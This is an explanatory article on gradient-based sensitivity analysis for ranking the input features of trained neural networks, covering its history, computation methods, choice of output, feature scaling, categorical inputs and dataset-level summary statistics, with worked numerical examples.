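# Gradient-based sensitivity analysis for ranking the features of trained neural networks, and its limits

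## What a gradient ranking measures and where the method came from

Gradient-based sensitivity analysis ranks the input features of a trained neural network by how strongly the output responds to a small change in each one. A feature is a single input variable, such as a column in a table of customers, a pixel in an image, or one coordinate of the vector that represents a word. The analyst computes the slope of the output with respect to every feature, usually at many inputs from a dataset, and sorts the features by the size of those slopes. Engineers, ecologists, credit-risk modellers and weather forecasters have used the method under names such as saliency, partial derivatives and adjoint sensitivity.

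Training a network adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit the training data. The weights are then fixed, and the network is a function that takes an input x = (x₁, x₂, …), a complete list of feature values, and returns a number f(x). If the network has several outputs, the analyst picks one to study. For a classifier, this is often a logit, the score for a class before the network turns its scores into probabilities.

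If raising x₁ by 0.01 while holding every other feature fixed raises the output by 0.03, the slope is 0.03 divided by 0.01, or 3. The partial derivative of f with respect to x₁ is the value this ratio approaches as the change in x₁ shrinks towards zero. A feature's sensitivity is its partial derivative at a particular input, and the gradient is the list of all the sensitivities at that input. A ranking orders the features by the absolute value of their sensitivities, largest first, because the sign only shows whether the output goes up or down. None of these calculations use the correct answers, so the gradient describes what the network computes, whether or not its output is correct.

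### Four questions that share the name "feature importance"

*Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (Horel, Mison and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to predict which credit-card customers would default. Its 23 input features included each customer's credit limit. Someone who asks how important the credit limit is to this network could mean any of four things.

They might want the sensitivity: how fast does the predicted risk change if the recorded limit goes up slightly?

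They might instead want to know how much the limit contributed to one customer's score. This is attribution, which measures a feature's share of the difference between a prediction and the prediction at a reference input, called the baseline. Attribution requires a baseline, and changing the baseline changes the question. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, describe a climate example in which Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict global mean temperature from a map of a year's temperatures. The attributions spread across the tropics and subtropics when the baseline was all zeros, but highlighted land and the midlatitude oceans when it was the average for 1850–1880. Both results are defensible, since the first explains why a year came out at 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C, and the second explains why it was warmer than the nineteenth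 century.

A third concern is model reliance, which is how much the network's prediction error grows when the information in a feature is destroyed, for instance by shuffling the credit limits among the customers. It matters to a bank deciding whether to keep paying for a data source. Measuring it requires the true outcomes, because prediction error compares the predictions with them.

Intervention means setting a feature to a chosen value and recomputing the output. An analyst can also intervene on an internal activation, a number that a unit inside the network computes. Intervening in the network is easy for anyone with access, but the results may not match those of an intervention in the world. Banks tend to give high credit limits to customers they already trust, so a network trained on their records may well associate a high limit with low risk. Raising a struggling customer's limit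 could still make default more likely, and probing the network would not reveal this.

For a simple enough model, the four answers come from the same few numbers. One example is f = 3x₁ + x₂, where the two features vary independently around zero with variance 1 and f predicts its target perfectly. The table compares f with a nonlinear function, g = x₁² + x₂, under the same conditions and with both features normally distributed. Each cell gives the value for x₁, then the value for x₂.

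| Quantity | f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1) | g = x₁² + x₂ at the input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 3 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Attribution, with an all-zero baseline | 3 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Model reliance (growth in mean squared error after shuffling) | 18 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Intervention (change in output when the feature is set to 3) | 6 and 2 | 9 and 2 |

In the linear case, the other measures all follow from the slope. The attribution is the slope times the feature's distance from the baseline. The effect of an intervention is the slope times the size of the change, and the growth in squared error is twice the squared slope times the feature's variance. If the real target is 3x₁ + x₂ and the two features are independent causes, intervening on one of them in the world has the same effect as intervening on the model's input, because changing one cause leaves the other unchanged.

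The four orderings can still disagree. At the input (1, 5), the attributions in f are 3 and 5, which puts x₂ ahead, while the sensitivities remain 3 and 1. In a linear model, though, the slopes, the baseline and the spread of each feature are enough to convert one measure into another.

A nonlinear function has no fixed slope to convert. The slope of g with respect to x₁ is 2x₁, so it is zero at x₁ = 0 and 6 at x₁ = 3. At the input in the table, x₁ ranks last by sensitivity, yet shuffling x₁ does twice as much damage as shuffling x₂, and setting it to 3 changes the output more than four times as much. Gradient times input, a popular attribution shortcut that multiplies the slope by the feature's value, is also wrong here. At x₁ = 3 it attributes 18 to x₁, but moving x₁ from 0 to 3 adds only 9 to the output. Where features interact, the slope for one feature also depends on the values of the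 others.

Sensitivities and attributions can be poor substitutes for each other, even in a small network that fits its data well. Higgs and colleagues trained such a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose chaotic solutions trace a butterfly shape with two lobes. The forecasts were close to perfect (an R² of 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). Near the centre of the butterfly, two of the three features are close to zero, and a slight push decides which lobe the system enters next. The sensitivities to those two features peak there, but gradient times input gives them almost no attribution because it multiplies a large slope by a value near zero. Over 500 sampled points, the correlation between sensitivities and attributions of this kind lay between −0.08 and 0.02. Dropping the signs raised it to 0.35 at most.

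### From pruning inputs to saliency maps

Early users of the method mostly wanted smaller networks, because measuring a feature costs money and irrelevant features give a network more chances to fit noise. In 1990 Ruck, Rogers and Kabrisky published a method for selecting the inputs of a multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which each layer of units feeds the next. In *Characterization of Multilayer Perceptrons and Their Application to Multisensor Automatic Target Detection* (1990), Ruck reported that a "saliency measure" ranked inputs much as a conventional statistical technique did, and that the perceptron effectively ignored useless inputs. Agreement with an older technique makes a ranking plausible but does not prove that the network relies on its features in that order of importance.

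Steppe (1994), in *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks*, explains how Ruck's measure worked. Ideally, the derivatives would be evaluated on a grid covering the whole input space, but ten features with ten grid points each make ten billion combinations. Ruck instead took each training example, varied one feature at a time across its range while keeping the others at their recorded values, and added up the absolute derivatives of all the outputs at all the points. With 500 training examples and the same ten features and grid points, this gives 50,000 points, many of them combinations that never occurred in the data. Guo and Uhrig, who wanted to know which variables influenced the heat rate of a nuclear power plant, averaged absolute derivatives over the recorded data alone, which is closer to what most people do now.

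Steppe also reports an early attempt by Priddy to connect these derivatives with classification error. Suppose a network sorts inputs into K classes and its outputs approximate the true class probabilities. Then the derivatives of the network's estimate of its own chance of error, summed over the same points, total at most K − 1 times Ruck's measure. So small changes to a feature with almost no saliency can hardly shift the estimated error. The bound is only an upper limit, so a feature with a large saliency may still have little effect on the error. The bound also does not cover large changes, such as removing the feature altogether.

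The survey *Feature Saliency Measures* contrasts derivative-based measures with a competing approach, in which researchers judged a feature by the size of the weights leading out of it.

Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete gave an explicit procedure for pruning features in a 1994 conference paper, which is attached to Zurada's progress report on modelling chip fabrication, *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1993). The procedure trains the network, combines the sensitivities over the training set, sorts the features, finds the largest gap in the sorted list, deletes the features below it, and retrains. In a first test with four features, one of them irrelevant, it correctly identified the one to delete, and the smaller network reached the same accuracy in fewer training cycles. When the researchers instead deleted a feature ranked above the gap, the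 mean squared error stuck at about 0.25, against a target of 0.001.

In the second test, seven of the 20 features influenced the outputs, but the experimenters had made the influence of two of these very weak. Both ranked below some features that had no connection with the outputs. Zurada and his co-authors thought this harmless at the level of error to which they had trained the network, and for pruning they were probably right. But the result was also an early sign that the bottom half of a gradient ranking can mislead anyone who wants to know which features matter in the world.

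The method's history in ecology is a little unclear. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020), which describes a software package for the statistics language R, credits the "partial derivatives method" to several papers, the earliest from 1995. That paper, *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability* (Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek), used the size of the whole gradient to choose among trained networks, on the theory that a network with a smaller gradient has fitted less noise. It did not rank features. Dimopoulos and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of four curve-fitting tasks. The correlation between the summed squared gradient and the error on unseen points ranged from 0.09 to 0.87 across tasks, so the gradient alone was an unreliable guide to that error. By 2003 the method was clearly being used to judge features. *Review and comparison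 of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003) ranked partial derivatives first among seven methods compared for ecological models.

Baehrens and colleagues (2010) applied the gradient to individual classifications, asking which features would push a particular case towards or away from its predicted class. Simonyan and colleagues (2013) did the same for images, taking the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel and displaying the sizes as a picture, the saliency map. The purpose had shifted from ranking features across a whole dataset, which an engineer needs for pruning inputs, to explaining single predictions. Someone looking at a saliency map usually wants to know why the network called this picture a dog, which is a question about attribution, but the gradient still measures sensitivity.

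Meteorologists had already been computing the same quantity. A weather model is also a function, which maps the current state of the atmosphere to its state a few days later, and forecasters want to know which details of the initial state a forecast depends on. They find out with an adjoint model, which carries the derivative of one forecast quantity, such as the wind energy in a region, backwards through the calculation to every initial value at once. Higgs and colleagues cite work on the technique from 1986 and point out that a saliency map is the same mathematical object, with a neural network in place of the physical equations.

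### Why the method persists

Gradients are used mainly because they take little computation. Estimating sensitivities by changing each feature slightly takes one extra run of the network per feature, or 150,528 runs for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A backward pass works through the network's operations in reverse order and computes the derivatives of one output with respect to all the features at once, so each input needs only about one pass. Software for training networks can already do this, because training also uses derivatives, and the network does not have to be retrained. Methods that add or remove features one at a time and rebuild the network at each step are far slower, and Pizarroso and colleagues note that the results of these methods can depend on the order of the steps.

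Horel and colleagues used gradients to rank the features in the credit-card data over 25,000 customers in 0.5 seconds. LIME, which fits a separate simple model around each prediction, took six hours on the same network. The two top-five lists had four features in common. This overlap is some evidence that the gradient ranking is right about the most prominent features, but it doesn't prove the ranking correct, because LIME is itself an approximation.

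Neural networks are taking over forecasting work that physical models used to do, and researchers now apply the old adjoint diagnostics to these networks. Higgs and colleagues review several recent cases. Laloyaux and colleagues (2025) used gradients to rank types of weather observation by their influence on the forecast error of GraphDOP, a network trained directly on observations. The resulting order was sensible. Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) compared a network's sensitivities for the cyclone Xynthia with those of a physical model, and both linked the storm's strengthening to the same narrow filament of moisture. Vonich and Hakim (2026) used gradients through the forecasting network GraphCast to find corrections to its starting data. These corrections cut the error of ten-day forecasts by 86%.

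Tian and colleagues (2026) found that GraphCast's derivatives were numerically exact but overstated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten compared with a conventional weather model. The derivatives also lacked the upstream pattern expected from physics.

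## Computing sensitivities at one input and putting features on one scale

A gradient ranking starts with the sensitivities at a single input. Software can compute them almost exactly once the analyst has chosen which output to differentiate and which units to measure the features in. Either choice can change which feature ranks first.

### The chain rule, layer by layer

Each unit in a simple network multiplies the values from the layer below by its weights, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. It then applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the total. A common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

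Both steps are easy to differentiate. If a value from the layer below rises slightly, the unit's total changes by the weight times that rise. If the total rises slightly, the unit's output changes by the slope of the activation function times that rise. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 when the total is positive and 0 when it is negative. The chain rule combines these steps by multiplying the weights and slopes along each path from a feature to the output, then adding the products for all the paths.

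Take a network with two features, two hidden units and one logit:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), z = h₁ + 2h₂

At the input (1, 0.5) the totals are 1.5 and 0.5. Both are positive, so both slopes are 1, and the logit is 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.5. The path from x₁ through h₁ contributes 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, and the path through h₂ contributes 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. The sensitivity to x₁ is therefore 4. The two paths from x₂ contribute −1 and 2, so the sensitivity to x₂ is 1.

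Larger networks have too many paths to list by hand. With three hidden layers of 256 units, there are almost 17 million for each feature. Pizarroso and colleagues compute the same sum with matrices. Let W₁, W₂ and so on be the layers' weight matrices, and let D₁, D₂ and so on be diagonal matrices holding the activation slopes at this input. With one hidden layer the gradient is W₂D₁W₁, and each further layer adds another W and another D. In the example, W₂ is (1, 2), D₁ has ones on its diagonal, and W₁ has the rows (2, −1) and (1, 1), so the gradient is (4, 1).

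The slopes, unlike the weights, depend on the input. At (1, −0.5) the logit is again 2.5, but the total for h₂ is now negative, so its slope is 0 and the sensitivities are 2 and −1.

### Reverse mode, finite differences and the complex step

The amount of computation depends on which end the multiplication starts from. The backward pass, or reverse-mode differentiation, starts at the output. It multiplies (1, 2) by D₁ to get (1, 2), then multiplies that by W₁ to get (4, 1). Each intermediate result is a single row of numbers. Starting at the input means picking one feature and following a small change in it forwards. For x₁, the hidden units change at the rates 2 and 1, and the logit at the rate 4. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, estimate that such a forward sweep takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network, and it gives the sensitivity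 to only one feature.

*On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) notes that, for smooth functions, reverse mode takes a constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function. Reverse mode also takes extra memory, because the backward pass needs values from the forward pass. For instance, *Autograd mechanics*, part of the documentation for the popular neural network library PyTorch, explains that the software must keep x to differentiate x².

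An analyst without access to the network's internals can still use finite differences, which divide the change in output by a small change δ in one feature. A forward difference compares the output after the step with the original output. A central difference compares the outputs after a step up and a step down, so its error shrinks with δ² instead of δ.

A very small δ makes the estimate inaccurate, because computers store a limited number of digits and subtracting two nearly equal outputs leaves few correct digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, PyTorch's default, 1 + 10⁻⁸ rounds to exactly 1, so a forward difference with δ = 10⁻⁸ would give x₁ in the example a sensitivity of zero instead of the correct 4.

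The complex-step method avoids the subtraction. The analyst adds an imaginary amount iδ to the feature, runs the network in complex arithmetic and divides the imaginary part of the output by δ. Setting x₁ to 1 + iδ makes h₁ equal to 1.5 + 2iδ, h₂ equal to 0.5 + iδ and z equal to 2.5 + 4iδ, so the sensitivity is 4. Every step of the code must handle complex numbers. For a ReLU, the programmer has to decide when a complex total counts as positive, for instance by looking only at its real part.

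| Method | Cost for P features | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse mode | One forward and one backward pass | Rounding |
| Forward mode | P sweeps, each about twice the cost of a run | Rounding |
| Forward difference | P + 1 runs | Step too large, or cancelled digits |
| Central difference | 2P runs | Step too large, or cancelled digits |
| Complex step | P runs in complex arithmetic | Step size, negligible when the step is tiny |

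*Novel sensitivity method for evaluating the first derivative* (2021) compares three of these methods on a formula with a known derivative. As the step shrank, the forward-difference error fell until the step reached about 10⁻⁸, then grew. The central-difference error also fell at first, but began to grow at a step of about 10⁻⁵. The complex-step error kept falling to about 10⁻¹⁶, the limit of 64-bit arithmetic.

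The same paper then applies the methods to a trained network with 100 hidden units, using a step of 10⁻¹⁵ throughout. The errors were 0.145 for the forward difference, 0.0022 for the central difference and 0.000029 for the complex step. This comparison is unfair to finite differences, because the paper's earlier test showed that such a small step makes them very inaccurate. The complex-step error probably comes from the network's imperfect fit, since the paper measured errors against the derivative of the formula the network was trained to approximate, not the network's own derivative.

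Reverse mode is about as accurate as the complex step and takes far less computation when there are many features, so it is normally the better choice when a backward pass is available. Blondel and Roulet see finite differences as mainly useful for black-box functions of a few variables and for testing whether gradient code is correct.

### What software returns at a kink

A ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive inputs. It has no derivative at exactly zero, but software still returns a number there. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) explain in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* that any value from 0 to 1 is mathematically defensible, and that TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all use 0. PyTorch's general rule for such points is to use the smallest valid slope if the function is convex.

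In the example, the total for h₂ is exactly zero at the input (1, 0). Setting the slope there to 0, the standard choice, gives sensitivities of 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. A slope of 1 would give 4 and 1, and a slope of ½ would give 3 and 0, which removes x₂ from the ranking. No single slope can represent the actual behavior, because a small change in x₂ in either direction raises the logit.

The computed slope can even depend on how someone wrote the code. Bertoin and colleagues point out that s × (ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + x) is always zero, so adding it to ReLU(x) doesn't change the function. But it changes the slope the software computes at zero from 0 to s.

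In exact arithmetic, a total would almost never be exactly zero, but rounding makes this more likely. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and ran each on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Changing the slope at zero from 0 to 1 altered the computed derivatives somewhere in the dataset for every set of weights at 16-bit precision, for 40% at 32 bits and for none at 64 bits.

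These were derivatives with respect to the weights, and a single affected case was enough to count, so the sensitivities at any one input will be affected much less often. A worried analyst can repeat the calculation at 64 bits. More precision won't help when the input to a ReLU network without biases is all zeros, because every total is then exactly zero and the software returns a gradient of zero.

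### Which output to differentiate

Many two-class networks compute one logit z and convert it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of this curve is p(1 − p). In the example, z = 2.5, so p = 0.924 and the slope is 0.070. Multiplying the logit's sensitivities, 4 and 1, by this slope gives the probability's sensitivities, 0.28 and 0.07.

The order is the same, since both numbers shrink by the same factor. But that factor varies between inputs, from 0.25 when p = 0.5 to only 0.001 when p = 0.999, so an average over probabilities gives most weight to borderline cases. Suppose a second input has p = 0.5 and logit sensitivities of 1 and 3. Averaging the logit sensitivities over the two inputs gives 2.5 and 2, which ranks x₁ first, but averaging the probability sensitivities gives about 0.27 and 0.41, which ranks x₂ first.

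The analyst can also differentiate the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For classifiers, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. If the example input belongs to the class with p = 0.924, the sensitivities of the loss are −0.30 and −0.08, and if it belongs to the other class, they are 3.70 and 0.92. Averaging these sensitivities over many inputs therefore gives most weight to the inputs that the network got badly wrong. Computing the loss also requires the correct answer for each input.

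With several classes, the logit and the probability can rank features differently even at one input. Such networks have a logit for each class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Write g_k for the sensitivity of class k's logit to some feature. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive a formula for the probability of class c, which one can rearrange as

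sensitivity of p_c = p_c × (sum over the other classes k of p_k × (g_c − g_k))

The sensitivity of a probability depends on the logits' sensitivities only through their differences. Suppose raising x₁ lifts every logit at the rate 5, while raising x₂ lifts only the "dog" logit, at the rate 1. Ranking by the dog logit puts x₁ first, even though x₁ has no effect on the probability of "dog". Networks can shift all their logits together in this way, and Lerma and Lucas give this as a reason to prefer probabilities in general. They also show that, when c is the correct class, dividing the sensitivity of p_c by −p_c gives the sensitivity of the loss, so ranking features by the loss or by p_c gives the same order at any one input.

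The same algebra applies to Grad-CAM, which builds heatmaps from gradients at an internal layer of an image network. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the Grad-CAM heatmap for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit heatmap and each other class's logit heatmap. The subtraction can remove a region that belongs to another object in the image.

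The case for logits is that their sensitivities do not fade as the network becomes confident. Lerma and Lucas themselves suggest logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, which clearly include the plain gradient of a probability. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) provides some experimental support. It reports that the results of gradient methods differed considerably between logits and probabilities, and that explaining logits located the relevant region better.

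The difference between two logits, say "dog" minus "wolf", avoids both problems, because it removes any shift that they share and its gradient does not shrink as the network becomes more confident. It is useful for explaining why the network chose one class over a particular rival. Where there is no obvious rival, the log-odds of the class, log(p/(1 − p)), rank the features at each input exactly as the probability does, but without the factor p(1 − p) in the gradient. The log-odds are probably the safest default for a ranking over many inputs.

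Networks that predict quantities have a similar problem if they have many outputs. A weather network may forecast a whole map, but a gradient is the derivative of a single number. Higgs and colleagues differentiated each output of their small Lorenz network separately and added up the absolute values. That takes one backward pass per output, so studies of large weather models often add or average the outputs first and differentiate once. If a feature's derivative is 3 for one output and −3 for another, adding the absolute values gives the feature a score of 6, while adding or averaging the outputs first gives it 0.

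### Units and spread

A sensitivity is a change in output per unit of the feature, so it depends on the unit. If a bank records credit limits in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the sensitivity to the limit becomes a thousand times larger, even though the customers and the predictions are the same.

The usual remedy is to multiply each sensitivity by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how far its values typically lie from their mean. Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the worked example have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The scaled sensitivities are then 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and 1 × 1 = 1, so x₂ now ranks above x₁ because it varies ten times as much.

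Both rankings are valid, but they have different uses. An engineer needs the raw sensitivities to find the effect of a measurement error of 0.01 in either feature's original units. The scaled sensitivities show which feature's ordinary variation moves the output more, at least if the network is close to linear over that range.

Many people standardise features before training, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Pizarroso and colleagues recommend normalising the inputs for sensitivity analysis, because the raw derivatives can otherwise be misleading. The software then differentiates with respect to the standardised features, so its sensitivities already include the scaling, and multiplying them by the standard deviation would apply it twice.

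The scaled ranking depends on the data as well as the network. If the bank applied the same network to a new group of customers in which x₁ had a standard deviation of 0.5, the scaled sensitivity to x₁ at the same input would be 2, and x₁ would rank first again.

Another common way of preparing data is to divide each feature by its largest absolute value. That value measures the feature's greatest distance from zero, which can be large even when the feature hardly varies. If x₁ stays close to 1 and never exceeds 1.3, while the largest absolute value of x₂ is 3, the scaled sensitivities are 5.2 and 3. x₁ again ranks first, although its standard deviation is still only 0.1.

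Changing an output's unit multiplies all of its sensitivities by the same factor, so the feature ranking for that output stays the same. The unit can affect the ranking when the analyst adds up sensitivities across several outputs. If the outputs are pressure in pascals and temperature in kelvins, the pressure terms will usually be much larger than the temperature terms and dominate the sum.

### Elasticities and gradient times input

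Economists often compare elasticities, the percentage changes in the output for a 1% change in each feature. A feature's elasticity equals its sensitivity times its value, divided by the output. In the example, the elasticities of the logit are 4 × 1 / 2.5 = 1.6 and 1 × 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2.

Elasticities do not change when a feature is converted from dollars to thousands of dollars, but they do depend on where the feature's zero lies. A temperature of 10 °C is 283 K, so its elasticity is 28 times larger in kelvins than in degrees Celsius. Elasticities are also unreliable when the output is close to zero, as a logit is when the predicted probability is near 0.5. They work best for quantities such as prices and populations, which are always positive and have a natural zero.

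At a single input, all elasticities have the same divisor, the output, so they rank features in the same order as gradient times input. In the example, these products are 4 × 1 = 4 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Higgs and colleagues derive the shortcut from a straight-line approximation. If the network had the same slopes all the way from the all-zero input to x, then f(x) − f(0) would equal the sum of each feature's value times its sensitivity. The shortcut therefore implicitly uses the all-zero input as a baseline, even though the analyst never chose one.

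The approximation is poor in the example. The logit is 0 at the all-zero input and 2.5 at (1, 0.5), so the attributions should add up to 2.5, but they add up to 4.5. This is because the unit h₂ is inactive at the all-zero input and becomes active only partway to (1, 0.5), while gradient times input is calculated as if it were active all the way. For a ReLU network without biases, the sum would be exact.

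The hidden baseline also makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point. Suppose someone adds 10 to every value of x₂ and adjusts the biases so that the network's output stays the same. The sensitivities are still 4 and 1, but x₂ is now 10.5, so gradient times input gives 4 and 10.5 instead of 4 and 0.5. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows this with images. Shifting the input by a constant changed the heatmaps for gradient times input but not those for the plain gradient.

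Whether zero is a sensible baseline depends on the data. In an image, zero often means a black background, but a black object will then get no attribution, however much it matters. Higgs and colleagues note that the Lorenz system never visits the all-zero state in its raw coordinates. Standardising the features moves the hidden baseline to their mean, which is usually easier to interpret, but the average of many weather maps may not be a possible weather map either.

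Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, measured how much this matters. They generated data from known formulas, trained networks on the data, and correlated each method's output with the true effect of each feature on each case. Gradient times input did well when the effects were linear. Its results were worse and less stable when the effects were nonlinear, especially if the features were unscaled or divided by their largest absolute value. Methods with an adjustable baseline performed well again when Koenen and Wright set it to the features' means. The plain gradient did badly under every scaling, as expected, because it does not measure a feature's contribution.

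### Changing the scale's shape

Scaling by standard deviations corrects for a change of unit, but not for a nonlinear transformation, such as taking the logarithm of income or replacing a test score by its percentile. The network can compute the same predictions from the transformed feature, but the sensitivity changes by a factor that depends on the feature's value.

Replacing a feature with its logarithm multiplies its sensitivity by the feature's value. If both features in the example enter as logarithms, the sensitivities at (1, 0.5) become 4 and 0.5, which equal gradient times input.

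Replacing each feature with its percentile, written as a number u between 0 and 1, is a more drastic change. It gives every feature the same uniform distribution. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, consider f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The sensitivities to x₁ and x₂ are both 1 everywhere.

But in the tails of a bell curve, a tiny change in percentile corresponds to a large change in x. The sensitivity to u is about 2.5 at the median and about 226 at x = 3. Roustant and colleagues show that the average squared sensitivity, which was 1 for x, is infinite for u. Each feature's total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that involves that feature alone or with others, remains one half.

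If only x₁ enters as a percentile, the two features still contribute equally to the output, but the average squared sensitivity is infinite for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Dividing by standard deviations does not help, because the average for x₁ remains infinite. In a real dataset the average would be finite, but the few most extreme cases would dominate it, and it would tend to grow as more data were added.

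Nothing in the network determines the right scale. Someone ranking income against age has to decide whether an extra $1,000 means the same to a poor household as to a rich one, and the ranking will depend on that decision.

### Binary, categorical and word inputs

A customer either has a mortgage or does not, so this feature cannot change by a small amount. Software will still return a derivative for it, because the network's formula accepts any number, but that derivative describes inputs that cannot occur.

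If a network's output is 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5), where x is 0 or 1, the slope is 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, but switching x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. Running the network with the feature at 0 and at 1 and subtracting the outputs gives the actual change. This takes one extra run per binary feature at each input, which is little computation for a table with a few dozen columns.

If a network is nearly linear, the derivative is a safe estimate of the effect of switching a binary feature on, because in a linear model the two are equal. Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, trained a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Each feature recorded whether a word occurred in the review. He differentiated as though these features were continuous and averaged the derivatives over the test reviews. "Excellent" and "great" had the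 largest positive averages, and "worst" and "waste" the largest negative ones. He then used the averages as the weights of a linear classifier, which agreed with the network on 99.6% of 25,000 reviews.

Results were mixed in the simulations of Koenen and Wright. The gradients for binary features correlated strongly and negatively with the true effects on individual cases, probably because of how the networks interpolated around 0 and 1. But in the coarser task of separating the ten features that mattered from the ten that did not, the gradient did almost perfectly when the features were categorical or had linear effects. The simulated features were independent and did not interact, which made the task easier than it would be with most real data.

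Standardising can make binary features look less important than they are. If 1% of customers have a flag, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so scaling divides its sensitivity by ten. The scaled value is suitable for measuring how much the flag contributes to variation across all customers, but misleading as a measure of its effect on the customers who have it.

Features with several categories need an encoding, and the encoding affects the derivative. Numbering the categories 1, 2, 3 imposes an artificial order, and the derivative then describes a small step from, say, "married" towards "divorced". One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. The derivative for a single column describes a small change in that column while the others stay fixed, such as raising "divorced" slightly above 0 while "married" stays at 1, which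 produces an input that matches no real category.

Switching categories lowers one column and raises another, so the natural estimate of the effect is the derivative for the new category minus the derivative for the old one. The individual derivatives mean little. Because the columns always add up to 1, adding the same amount to all their weights and subtracting it from the bias leaves every prediction unchanged. This changes the individual derivatives but not the differences between them.

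Language networks look up each word in a table and replace it with a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training. Blondel and Roulet point out that one can differentiate such a lookup with respect to the entries in the table, but not with respect to an entry's position. So there is no derivative with respect to the word itself, only one for each coordinate of its vector.

In a second experiment, Hechtlinger gave each word a vector of 50 coordinates and scored the word by the length of its gradient, the square root of the sum of the 50 squared sensitivities. Many of the top-ranked phrases made sense, such as "painfully dull after", but in "ape was outstanding" the word with the largest gradient was "ape". He suggested this was due to the neighbouring "was outstanding", since the network read three words at a time. A large gradient at "ape" means that changing its vector would change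 the output, not that "ape" made the review positive.

The length of the gradient also measures the slope in the steepest direction, and there may be no word in that direction. To estimate the effect of replacing one word with another, the analyst subtracts the old word's vector from the new one's, multiplies each coordinate of the difference by the output's sensitivity to that coordinate, and adds the products. If the sensitivities are 3 and −1 and the replacement changes the coordinates by −0.1 and 0.5, the estimated change in output is −0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8.

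The distance between two words is rarely small, so this straight-line estimate can be far off and is useful mainly for shortlisting replacements. Hechtlinger's network read up to 400 words from a dictionary of 5,000, which allows about two million single-word replacements. One backward pass gives the sensitivities needed to score them all, and the analyst can then run the network on the most promising few.

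## Combining sensitivities across a dataset

The gradient usually differs from one input to the next, so ranking features for a whole network requires combining each feature's sensitivities into one number. Analysts use several statistics for this, and two of them can rank the same features in opposite orders.

### Five summary statistics

A feature's sensitivities at N inputs, s₁ to s_N, can be summarized in several ways. The signed mean is their ordinary average, and the standard deviation measures how far they typically lie from it. The mean absolute value is their average after dropping the signs. The maximum is the largest absolute value. The root-mean-square sensitivity is the square root of the average squared sensitivity, √((s₁² + … + s_N²)/N).

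Pizarroso and colleagues demonstrate their NeuralSens package on 1,500 cases generated from the formula

y = x₁² − 0.5x₂ + a little noise

A third feature, x₃, does not appear in the formula. All three features are independent and standard normal. The true sensitivities are 2x₁, −0.5 and 0, which give the following summaries.

| Statistic | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
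| Standard deviation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Root mean square | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Maximum | about 7 | 0.5 | 0 |

The signed mean ranks x₂ first. It gives x₁ the same score as the irrelevant x₃ because x₁'s positive slopes on one side of zero cancel its negative slopes on the other. The root mean square ranks x₁ first, with four times the score of x₂.

A trained network with ten hidden units came close to these values. The signed mean and standard deviation were roughly 0 and 2 for x₁, and −0.5 and 0 for x₂. For x₃ they were −0.003 and 0.030, with a root mean square of 0.030. The match was looser at individual inputs, with sensitivities to x₂ of −0.45 and −0.35 at the first two cases in the data.

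Cancellation can even rank an influential feature below a trivial one. Horel and colleagues simulated y = cos x₁ + sin x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + 0.01x₅ with standard normal features. The signed mean for x₁ should be 0, which is less than the 0.01 for x₅, although x₁ matters far more. They used the root mean square instead, and their network's scores matched the formula. The scores for x₁ and x₂ were about equal, x₃ scored twice as high as x₄, and x₅ was negligible. They also rescaled the scores to add up to 100. This makes a chart easier to read, but each feature's share then depends on the others, and the shares add up to 100 even if the network hardly responds to any feature.

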